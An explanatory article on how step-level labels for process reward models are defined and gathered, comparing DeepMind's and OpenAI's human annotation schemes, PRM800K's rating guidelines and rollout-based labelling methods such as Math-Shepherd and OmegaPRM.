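# How step-level correctness labels for process reward models are defined and collected

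## What is a step label, and what can "correct" mean?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually one produced by a language model. It is a type of reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Reward models learn to score from labelled examples. For a PRM, each example is a step with a label, which may come from a human annotator, a program that samples continuations of the solution, or another language model. The meaning of "correct" in these labels is not fully settled.

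### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

The older and cheaper design is the outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether a solution's final answer is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two designs in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Both their ORM and their PRM predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, but the ORM's label at each step recorded whether the final answer was right, while the PRM's recorded whether the steps so far were right. Halfway through a solution there is no final answer to inspect, so the ORM's prediction there is at best an estimate of the chance that the final answer will be right.

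Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. They kept only the ORM's score at the last token (word fragment) of a solution. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM broadly enough to cover both designs, as any function that cuts a text into consecutive pieces and attaches a number to each. An ORM is then the trivial case with a single piece.

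People label steps to show the model where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong gives little information. Checking only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. But step labels are harder to collect, because a program can compare a final answer with the reference answer, while no equally simple program can check a step.

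### Cutting a solution into steps

Take a small problem that will serve throughout. Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note; how much change does she get? A language model writes:

1. "We need the cost of the pens and then the change."
2. "4 × 3 = 12."
3. "12 is a third of 20."
4. "20 − 12 = 9."
5. "Ana gets 9 dollars back."

Step 3 is false, though nothing later depends on it. Step 4 is false and ruins the answer, which should be 8.

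The line breaks determine what each label covers. Had the model written steps 2 to 4 as one paragraph, a true multiplication would share a single label with two false statements. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, to put one step on each line. They prompted a model with a few examples to solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the generator on them for one pass, only to teach it this format. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in the solutions it then produced. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, used generators without this formatting training and split each solution wherever a blank line occurred.

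Blank lines don't reliably show where one step ends and the next begins. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions from twelve generators, and some came in short, logically incomplete fragments while others came in long paragraphs that combined several inferences. The team removed every line break and asked a large Qwen model to put paragraph breaks back in at sensible places. The model altered the wording of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team discarded those whose final answer had changed. A survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes two other ways to divide solutions, which are to start a new step where the generator's confidence drops or to ask a language model to group sentences by purpose. It also describes PRMs that score every token instead of using steps.

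### From labels to a score for the whole solution

Suppose a solution has K steps. Let yᵢ be the label of step i, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let rᵢ be the model's score for it, a number between 0 and 1. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the two, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, write out for PRMs (without the leading minus sign, which minimisation requires):

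$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \right)$$

With natural logarithms, a good step that the model scores at 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a bad step with the same score adds about 2.30. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a little extra confidence lowers it. PRM800K also has a middle, "neutral" rating, and OpenAI's model predicts one of three labels after each step. Wang and colleagues found little difference between using three classes and two. Zhang and colleagues replace cross-entropy with squared error when the label is a fraction instead of a yes or no.

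Many datasets supply no labels after the first bad step, so the sum stops there. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the model is then learning to maximise the probability that the first error is at the labelled step. That probability is the product of the probabilities of "good" for every earlier step and "bad" for the labelled step.

To rank whole solutions one needs a single number for each. Two reductions are common:

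$$R_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} r_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{minimum}} = \min_i r_i$$

Scoring a solution by the product of its step scores can give a different ranking from scoring it by the minimum. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, while three steps at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 have a product of about 0.63 and a minimum of 0.70. The short solution therefore ranks higher by product, despite its one doubtful step, and the long one ranks higher by minimum. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, but the choice made little difference in their test. With neutral steps counted as good, selecting by product gave a right answer on 78.2% of problems and selecting by minimum on 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. They chose the product, as did Zhang and colleagues,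 while Wang and colleagues used the minimum.

OpenAI's team interprets the product of the step scores as the probability that every step is correct. This is sound if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, which is roughly what a model learns when its labels end at the first error. If each score instead estimates whether all the steps so far are correct, or whether the final answer will be correct, multiplying the scores counts an early error again at every later step.

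### Four meanings of a good step

A step is *locally correct* if it is valid given the steps before it, whether or not those steps are right. Step 5 of the pen problem is locally correct, because if the change is 9 dollars, Ana does get 9 dollars back. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a step like this, which is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise, an "accumulation error". They distinguish it from "native" errors, such as a miscalculation, by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it.

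*Prefix correctness* asks whether everything up to and including the step is free of error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue for attaching the label to this whole opening stretch, the prefix, because steps after an error inherit it and their individual correctness becomes ill-defined. If c_t is 1 when the first t steps contain no error and 0 otherwise, then

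$$c_{t+1} \le c_t$$

The labels can switch from good to bad once and can never switch back. The position of the first error therefore determines all of a solution's labels, and the last step's label also applies to the solution as a whole.

Premise links can give yet another answer. Suppose step 4 had read "20 − 12 = 8". It would depend on step 2 and the question, not on the false step 3, so Mukherjee and colleagues would call it correct, but it would still be bad under prefix correctness.

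*Value* looks forward. It is the probability that some particular model μ, continuing from the step, reaches the reference answer a*:

$$V_t = \Pr{}_{\mu}\left(\text{final answer} = a^{*} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\right)$$

Here x is the problem and s₁ to s_t are the steps so far. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality this way, as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) likewise treats the score as a probability of success from the prefix. V_t can't be observed directly, so in practice one estimates it by having the model finish the solution several times and counting how many attempts reach the correct answer.

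*Progress* is the change in value that the step brings about:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

V₀ is the value before anything has been written. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure because a step's value depends on both the merit of the step and how promising the position was before it. In the paper's example, a search can keep only a few partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and discards the position the helpful step started from.

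Here are the five steps of the pen problem under each meaning.

| Step | Local correctness | Prefix correctness | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "We need the cost … then the change" | correct | correct | 0.80 (assumed) | 0.00 |
| 2. "4 × 3 = 12" | correct | correct | 0.95 (assumed) | +0.15 |
| 3. "12 is a third of 20" | wrong | wrong | 0.90 (assumed) | −0.05 |
| 4. "20 − 12 = 9" | wrong | wrong | 0.10 (assumed) | −0.80 |
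| 5. "Ana gets 9 dollars back" | correct | wrong | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The starting value of 0.80 and the values after steps 1 to 4 are invented for illustration. The value after step 5 must be zero because the solution has ended on the wrong answer. Each entry in the progress column is the value after that step minus the value before it, so the column adds up to −0.80, the total change from the starting value to the final one.

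Step 2 is the only step that clearly does well in all four columns. Step 1 is correct and has a fairly high value, but it left that value unchanged at 0.80. Step 3 is false, but a model that continues from it will nearly always ignore it and answer 8. Step 5 is locally correct but fails in the other three columns. The location of the first error also depends on the column, since prefix correctness puts it at step 3, while the value column shows no problem until step 4.

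The last two columns also depend on which model continues the solution, while the two correctness columns, at least in principle, do not. A strong model might correct the error in step 4, which would raise the 0.10, and a weak one might fail from step 1 onwards. Setlur and colleagues observe that a very capable model succeeds from almost any step, so nearly every step shows zero progress.

Researchers disagree about which of these a PRM ought to score. Zhang and colleagues define a PRM as a model that judges the current step and a value model as one that predicts future success. They argue that training a PRM on a value model's labels confuses the two and does measurable harm. Setlur and colleagues argue that if the aim is to help a model find right answers, mathematical correctness is the wrong target, because a trivial, repetitive or even incorrect step may be worth rewarding when it helps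 the model reach one. Both positions are coherent, but they describe models with different jobs under the same name, so Gadetsky and colleagues need a footnote to say which sort of PRM they mean. *DuaShepherd* (2025) trains one model on both correctness and potential and reports better verification, which suggests that the two signals carry different information. A survey of reasoning evaluation, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), likewise treats a step's validity and its utility as independent criteria.

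### Two tests for a trained model

The choice of meaning also affects how one should read the results that researchers report, most of which come from two tests.

In best-of-N, a generator writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the pick counts as a success if its final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues tested values of N up to 1860, where their PRM solved 78.2% of problems, their ORM 72.4%, and majority voting 69.6%. A reward model can have little room to improve on majority voting. With N = 8, Zhang and colleagues report that majority voting averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks, while a perfect chooser would have reached 74.7%, because none of the eight solutions to the remaining problems was right. The result therefore depends heavily on the generator, and best-of-N doesn't check whether the steps are correct.

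For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues assembled 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level, in which human experts had marked the earliest error, if there was one. An error may be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The model under test must identify that step, or classify the solution as error-free if there is none. A PRM only outputs scores, so its users need a rule for converting them into one of these answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) picks the first step with a score below 0.5.

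The benchmark measures accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and on flawless ones (b), and combines the two in their harmonic mean, called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

One of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the first error in 53.1% of flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 95.3% of flawless ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two figures, is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2, compared with an ordinary average of 74.2. F1 is meant to give more weight to the lower figure. A model that approved every solution would score 0 on flawed solutions and 100 on flawless ones, for an ordinary average of 50 and an F1 of 0.

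ProcessBench tests prefix correctness, because the task is to find the earliest error. On the pen problem, the right response is step 3. A PRM that had learned the value column perfectly would give its first score below 0.5 to step 4, and so would be marked wrong. Best-of-N, by contrast, can miss a false step when the final answer is correct. If step 4 had read "20 − 12 = 8" and the final answer had been the correct 8 dollars, a reward model that picked this solution would get full credit despite the error in step 3.

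## What were human annotators asked to mark?

DeepMind and OpenAI both recruited people to check model-written solutions line by line. DeepMind's annotators looked only for the first serious mistake. OpenAI's annotators rated each step in turn on a three-way scale, and a step had to be more than true to earn the top rating.

### DeepMind's first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a GSM8K word problem, its reference solution, and their model's solution. The annotator had to mark the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. The instructions defined this as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which it is no longer possible to reach the correct solution "without undoing that step".

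Because of the "or", a step that meets either condition is a major mistake. In the pen problem, the aside "12 is a third of 20" doesn't prevent the solution from reaching the right answer, but the annotator should mark it because it is false. If the aside were missing and the next line read "20 + 12 = 32", nothing in that line would be false, but it would add the price to the banknote instead of subtracting it. The annotator should mark this step too, because a solution that continues from 32 won't arrive at 8 dollars of change unless it abandons that line.

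Like value, the condition about undoing a step concerns what can follow the step, but it doesn't depend on a particular model. The annotator judges whether a correct route is still open, regardless of how often a model would find it. The wording is ambiguous, because a later line could ignore the 32, and the annotator would have to decide whether that counts as undoing it.

The annotator marked the first major mistake in a solution, and that one mark determined the label of every step. The team labelled the steps before the mistake "correct", and the mistake and every step after it "incorrect". These are prefix-correctness labels, and nobody assessed the steps after the mistake separately.

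The final training set had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels, about six per solution. The validation set had another 162 solutions with 913 steps. The team had started with 675 problems but lost about a fifth of the data when it removed annotators who disagreed too often with their colleagues and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. Because it had so few labels, the team started its PRM from the finished ORM instead of an ordinary language model. The ORM had been trained on 96 sampled solutions per problem with automatic labels, and the team then fine-tuned it lightly on the human labels.

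To use their annotation budget efficiently, Uesato and colleagues chose only problems that their model tended to get wrong. They had the model solve each training problem many times, kept the problems on which the most common answer was incorrect, and had three solutions to each annotated. They did not select solutions by whether the final answer was right, so some could still be correct, and annotators saw a mixture of sound and flawed work on hard problems.

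The team had first asked annotators to also write a corrected version of the mistaken step, but the corrections were hard to use. Some gave the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which suits a language model badly because it writes from left to right. Others pulled the solution back towards the reference solution when the model had been following a different but valid approach. The team also could not easily measure whether two annotators agreed on a correction, although it could do so for the position of an error.

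Some cases were unclear even though the task was simple. When the team later had annotators check solutions with correct final answers, one annotator marked an error in a sound solution about counting fish because it had a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers would have accepted the solution.

*AutoPRM* (2024) reused the scheme almost unchanged to train PRMs as baselines for its own method. Its annotators worked on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. They saw a standard solution next to the model's and looked for the first "significant error", meaning a step whose reasoning is incorrect or that makes the correct solution unreachable until it is revised.

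The gain from DeepMind's human labels was modest. When reward models helped choose among 96 solutions per problem, the final-answer error rate was 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Uesato and colleagues also tried step labels that a program computes by matching intermediate numerical results, and the error rate with these was 15.9%. Lightman and colleagues attribute the small gap between PRM and ORM to the amount of human labelling, and argue that PRMs do better than ORMs once there are enough step labels. PRM800K has about eighty times as many labels as DeepMind's set.

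### OpenAI's ratings and what labellers could see

The labellers for PRM800K rated each step positive, negative or neutral, recorded as +1, −1 and 0 in OpenAI's *PRM800K* repository. All the solutions came from a single fine-tuned GPT-4 generator, because Lightman and colleagues considered this the best use of limited human labour.

OpenAI's labellers saw the correct final answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, had no reference solution. The team was concerned that a worked solution would bias labellers towards one path when a problem may have several. It provided the answer because knowing it sometimes helps labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. DeepMind's experience with corrected steps suggests that the concern was reasonable, since its annotators drifted back to the reference solution. But without one, OpenAI's labellers had to work out for themselves whether an unfamiliar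 argument about a competition-style problem was sound.

### Why OpenAI abandoned its first procedure

In phase 1, the generator proposed several alternatives for the next step and the labeller rated each one. If every alternative was negative, the labeller could write a step instead. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones.

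This gave labellers considerable control over where a solution went, and 85.1% of phase 1 solutions ended correctly, but the work was slow. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress towards an answer. Others contained so many negative steps that the labeller had to keep intervening. The alternatives at a given point also often repeated one another. Phase 1 supplied only about 40,000 labels, around 5% of the dataset.

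In phase 2, the generator wrote complete solutions in advance. Labellers rated the steps in order and stopped at the first negative one, a rule the team adopted partly to keep its comparison with ORMs simple. Labellers no longer wrote steps of their own, and they rated alternatives only where the first mistake occurred.

In one record that OpenAI prints in full, for example, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The generator's solution has sixteen steps and arrives at 320,000, while the right answer is 40,000. The labeller gave a 0 to the first step, which restates the task, and to the second, which suggests factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common factors. The third step, which wrongly claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ (the product is 320,000), got a −1.

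The labeller then rated four alternatives to this third step. Three were true statements or suggestions about factoring, and each got a 0. The fourth repeated the false factorisation and got a −1. The task ended there, after about four and a half minutes and a total of seven ratings. The labeller did not rate steps 4 to 16 of the original solution.

The labeller could also end a task by reaching a correct final answer, reporting the problem as broken, or giving up, for example when it was taking too long.

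### Choosing solutions that fool the current model

Phase 2 ran in ten rounds, which Lightman and colleagues call generations. In each round, the generator wrote multiple solutions to every problem, and the best PRM so far ranked them. The team sent labellers the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers, which it calls "convincing wrong-answer solutions". After each round, it retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far and used the new version to choose solutions for the next round. It sometimes took a fixed number of solutions from each problem and sometimes took the highest-ranked solutions overall, which meant more from some problems than from others.

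Active learning means picking the examples from which a model will learn most. Labeling an obviously bad solution helps little, because the PRM probably gives it a low score already. But if the PRM gives a high score to a solution that ends in the wrong answer, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, and human labels show which.

Human labels were too expensive for a direct test of this strategy, so the team ran a smaller experiment with its large PRM as the labeller. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. The large PRM labelled a step incorrect if it gave the step more than a 20% chance of being negative. Based on how performance improved with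 more data, the team estimated that the selected solutions were about 2.6 times as data-efficient as randomly chosen ones.

That is decent evidence for choosing convincing wrong answers, though it rests on simulated labels. The largest selected training set, which used 200 of the 1,000 solutions for each problem, performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because selecting so much of the pool reduced variety and limited the benefit. The experiment doesn't support the other half of the phase 2 procedure, retraining between rounds. When Lightman and colleagues retrained the small selecting model as labels accumulated, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expect some form of repeated retraining to help, but acknowledge that they have no concrete evidence.

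The selection rule also affected which mistakes labellers saw. Phase 2 normally included only solutions with wrong final answers, so labellers would not usually see a solution that had a false step but reached the correct answer. Some solutions with correct answers did get in, either because researchers inserted them deliberately or because the automatic grader, which OpenAI describes as conservative, sometimes rejects correct answers. DeepMind's selection had no such filter.

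### The size and balance of PRM800K

The team collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, it removed the labels it had used for quality control and those from tasks that labellers couldn't complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so the team added 4,500 from the MATH test set and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. Anyone who trains on PRM800K and tests on the standard MATH test set would therefore be testing partly on problems from the training data.

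| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Only 14.2% of solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of steps are correct, because a failed solution usually begins well and each sound step before the first error is labelled correct. Phase 1 shows the reverse pattern because labellers rejected many of the alternative steps while guiding the solution to a correct ending.

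A rough calculation suggests that the alternatives matter in phase 2 as well. If each of the 85.8% of solutions that end incorrectly contributed a single negative label, about 64,000 of the 800,000 labels, or 8%, would be negative. The table implies that 27% of labels are something other than correct. Some of the difference presumably comes from negative alternatives at the first mistake, as in the 20! record. Some may also come from neutral steps, if the team didn't count those as correct. The published percentages don't list neutral steps separately, so finding the true proportion of each rating requires counting the labels in the released files.

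### What made a step Great

OpenAI published its instructions to labellers with the data. The phase 2 instructions use the names Great, Okay and Bad for the positive, neutral and negative ratings, and add a fourth option, Unsure. A Great step had to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful.

*Correct* meant that nothing in the step was wrong. A mostly sound step with one false statement in it was Bad.

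A step was *verifiable* if a labeller could confirm it in about thirty seconds, or somewhat longer if they were rusty in the area. Labellers could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem if a quick web search would find it. A step that relied on something more obscure was Bad. A step that required pencil and paper to check was also Bad, on the grounds that the solution hadn't explained it well enough.

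A correct step can get the lowest rating, Bad, if it skips too much work. Suppose a solution expands (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to x⁴ − 10x³ + 35x² − 50x + 24 in one line. The expansion is right, but most people would want to write out the intermediate products before accepting it. Under the instructions, annotators should rate the line Bad, and in phase 2 that would also end the labelling of the solution. If the solution spread the expansion over three lines, every line could be rated Great.

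The requirement that a step be easy to check is not part of local or prefix correctness, or of DeepMind's definition, under which a correct expansion is not a mistake, however abrupt. A PRM trained on labels that follow this requirement learns partly to predict whether a person can easily check a step, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the step is false. This is useful for getting solutions that people can follow, but a drawback for finding errors in terse but expert work. The label also depends on the labeller, since someone who expands polynomials every day may not need pencil and paper to check an expansion.

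*Appropriate* meant that the step fitted the steps before it. A step that pointed out an earlier, unnoticed mistake could still be Great.

A step was *insightful* if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it didn't work. OpenAI told labellers that a step in the wrong direction could still be Great, provided that this wasn't immediately obvious, because the company wanted its models to learn to recover from failed attempts. For example, someone solving x² + 14x + 36 = 0 might first look for two whole numbers that multiply to 36 and add up to 14. There are none, so the solver will have to use the quadratic formula, but a labeller could still rate the step Great because it was a sensible thing to try.

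A positive rating therefore means that the labeller judged the step reasonable when the solution took it. It does not measure progress, the change in the model's chance of finishing correctly (its value). The search for two whole numbers may well lower that chance, in which case the step's progress is negative although its rating is positive.

*VersaPRM* (2025), which uses synthetic reasoning data to train a PRM for several subjects, closely follows OpenAI's criteria for good steps. A step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful, though a logical attempt that goes in the wrong direction is acceptable. As in OpenAI's criteria, a step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort, even if the step is true, but *VersaPRM* doesn't include the thirty-second limit.

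### Okay, Bad and Unsure

An Okay step was also correct, verifiable and appropriate, but added nothing of substance. Examples include restating the problem, repeating an earlier step, remarking that the problem was hard, and offering encouragement such as "Good job!"

Labellers also had to mark steps that stalled as Okay. The instructions give the example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A solution might begin by listing powers of 2, one per line: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. The first few lines are Great because the solver needs them to see that the last digits repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. After a while, listing more powers only delays noticing the pattern. OpenAI asked labellers to switch from Great to Okay at some point, and suggested that anywhere from 2⁶ to 2¹⁰ would be reasonable.

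The lines in that list are equally true and serve the same kind of purpose, but the rating changes with how many similar lines have come before. Two careful labellers could change the rating at different lines and both be following the instructions.

Bad covered much more than false statements. Apart from steps that were wrong or hard to verify, labellers were to give this rating to:

- gibberish, off-topic text and remarks that didn't follow from anything
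- attempts that were unreasonable for the problem, or that derailed the solution
- steps that led into an immediately obvious dead end, went in circles, or began a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop
- references to an outside link, or to a missing graph or picture, on which the solution relied

Several of the reasons for marking a step Bad have milder versions that get a better label. A step that leads to a dead end is Bad if anyone would see the dead end immediately, but it may be Great if the dead end is less obvious. Repetition is Okay if it only stalls the solution, but Bad once it clearly should have stopped.

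Unsure was for steps that the instructions didn't cover. OpenAI asked labellers to use it sparingly, and planned to review those steps and amend the instructions. Labellers who hesitated between two ratings were to pick whichever seemed justifiable instead of choosing Unsure, and OpenAI told them that they didn't have to be completely systematic. For example, in a problem about n!, a labeller might rate the line "n! = 1·2·…·n" Great, because recalling the definition is the way to start, or Okay, because everybody knows it. A cheerful remark in the middle of a solution might be Okay, or Bad if the tone seemed strange for mathematics. The data files have a field for steps that labellers didn't know how to label, which OpenAI describes as rarely used. Doubtful cases therefore mostly appear in the dataset as ordinary ratings, indistinguishable from clear ones.

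### An incomplete solution to x² + x = 0

Annotators applied a stricter rule to the final answer, which had to be correct and follow clearly from the reasoning. They could rate the last step Great only if the whole solution was complete. OpenAI illustrated this with the equation x² + x = 0, which has two solutions, 0 and −1. The ratings below are from the instructions, which use "good" to mean Great in this example.

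| Step | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0 | good | the factorisation is right |
| If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0 | good, or maybe okay | nothing false, but some confusion about x = 0 |
| Answer: x = −1 | bad | the solution never considers x = 0 |

The solution is wrong because it omits the case x = 0. Dividing by x is valid under the stated condition that x is not 0, and a later step could still cover x = 0. The solution becomes definitely wrong only when it gives an answer without covering that case. The labeller therefore marks the last line as the first error, although the solver probably overlooked the case one line earlier.

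DeepMind's definition gives the same result. The division is not a major mistake, because a solver can still reach both roots afterward without undoing any step. The answer "x = −1" is a major mistake, because it gives only one of the two roots as the full solution.

The instructions apply the same reasoning to a proof. The example doesn't state the claim, but the solutions evidently aim to show that every root of the equation is an integer. One solution finds x = −1, notes that it is an integer and ends with "QED". That "QED" is Bad, even though the claim is true, because the argument omits x = 0. If the solution also notes that 0 is an integer, the "QED" becomes good. The label on the closing line therefore covers the whole argument, as it does under prefix correctness.

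### The pen problem under both schemes

With the instructions in hand, one can label the pen problem as each group of annotators would have done.

| Step | DeepMind | OpenAI, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "We need the cost … then the change" | correct | Okay, possibly Great |
| 2. "4 × 3 = 12" | correct | Great |
| 3. "12 is a third of 20" | incorrect | Bad, and labelling stops |
| 4. "20 − 12 = 9" | incorrect | no label |
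| 5. "Ana gets 9 dollars back" | incorrect | no label |

Both schemes put the first error at step 3. For the later steps, DeepMind filled in "incorrect", while OpenAI left the labels out. The schemes also differ on step 1, because DeepMind had no intermediate rating. Annotation software still supports both approaches. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a guide to the data-labelling tool Potato, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks on the first incorrect step and the program marks every earlier step correct. The tool also has an optional neutral rating.

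Step 1 is also the only step where OpenAI's labeller has a real choice of rating, because it announces what the solution will do. The instructions allow Great for a step that sets a direction, but in the 20! record the labeller gave a 0 to the suggestion of factoring both numbers into primes, which sets a direction at least as clearly.

### Two definitions of neutral

In the main text of their paper, Lightman and colleagues define a positive step as correct and reasonable and a negative step as incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral label "indicates ambiguity". Their examples of neutral steps are a subtly misleading step and a poor suggestion that is still technically valid.

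The appendix defines the labels differently. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also advances the solution. All remaining steps are negative.

In the main text, a 0 means that the labeller had doubts about the step, while in the appendix it means that the labeller's only objection was that the step didn't advance the solution. The two definitions give some steps different labels. For example, "We need the cost of the pens and then the change" is correct and reasonable, so it is positive under the main text's definition but neutral under the appendix's if it doesn't advance the solution. A technically valid but unreasonable suggestion is neutral under the main text's definition and negative under the appendix's.

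Most of the other evidence supports the appendix. The instructions define Okay steps as correct and reasonable but redundant or stalling, and OpenAI likewise explains the first 0 in the 20! record as marking a step that isn't incorrect but makes no progress. The x² + x = 0 example, however, supports the main text. Its second step advances the solution, and the instructions allow "okay" only because the step creates some confusion about the case x = 0, which is very close to the main text's "subtly misleading".

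Labellers therefore had grounds for giving a 0 to a harmless step that added nothing and to a useful step that might confuse a reader, and the dataset stores the same number for both. "Correct, but adds nothing" is the better default reading of a 0 in PRM800K, although some zeros will mark steps that the labeller distrusted. According to the main text, the team accepted this ambiguity because a neutral rating let it put off deciding how to count such steps until it used the trained model.

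## How are labels computed from rollouts?

Researchers can estimate a step's value more cheaply, without human labels, by sampling continuations, known as rollouts, from a language model. This requires problems with known answers. They call this method Monte Carlo estimation, after the general technique of estimating a probability by random sampling.

Developers then usually use a step's estimated value as its correctness label, and most of the difficulties with these labels come from the difference between value and correctness.

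### Math-Shepherd's procedure

To label step i of a solution, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Keep the problem and the solution up to and including step i, and discard the rest.
2. Give this prefix to a completer, the model that will continue it, and sample N rollouts, each running to a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer aⱼ with the reference answer a*.
4. Turn the N comparisons into a hard label or a soft label.

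The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds, and the soft label is the fraction that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^{*} \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a_j = a^{*}\right]$$

Step 4 of the pen problem is "20 − 12 = 9". The completer receives the question and the first four steps and writes eight endings. If seven endings give 9 dollars of change, and in the other the completer corrects the subtraction and gets 8, step 4 receives a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125. The program computes both labels by comparing the eight final answers with the reference, without checking the subtraction in step 4.

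Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, and it ran N = 8 rollouts per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that solutions in the Math-Shepherd data average six to seven steps, which implies more than 20 million rollouts in total.

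The team trained its PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience. With only two possible labels, it could use ordinary language-model training, in which the PRM predicts one of two reserved tokens. The team named these tokens "has potential" and "no potential", which describe the labels more accurately than "correct" and "incorrect".

The labels also depend on the completer. In a small check against manual labels, Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer did much worse when its training data left out the problems it was completing. They conclude that a completer should have seen the problems beforehand. That should help it finish correct prefixes, but a model that remembers an answer may also reach it from a prefix that contains an error.

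### Binary search for the first error

If a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, sampling rollouts after every step is wasteful. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, an algorithm developed at Google that needs fewer rollouts because it finds the first error by repeatedly halving the range of steps it searches.

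Suppose a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer and its first error is in step 9. The completer samples eight rollouts after step 5. At least one succeeds, so the algorithm treats steps 1 to 5 as correct and searches the rest. It samples after step 7 and then after step 8, and some rollouts succeed both times. After step 9 all eight rollouts fail, so step 9 must be the first error. The search takes four probes, or 32 rollouts, while labelling all ten steps would take 80. Four probes are enough wherever the error is, because each one roughly halves the number of candidate steps. For a solution with M steps and k rollouts per probe, the number of rollouts grows as k log M instead of kM.

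The search assumes "no false positives or negatives", meaning that at least one rollout succeeds after every correct prefix and none succeeds after a flawed one. To make violations rarer, Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each training problem 32 times and dropped problems that it always failed or always solved. Rollouts fail even from correct prefixes when a problem is too hard, and succeed even from flawed ones when it is too easy.

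OmegaPRM also allows a step to be any run of consecutive tokens, regardless of line breaks. Its search stops once the remaining piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. Luo and colleagues had noticed that many step divisions in Math-Shepherd made little sense, and guessed that a PRM doesn't need meaningful boundaries.

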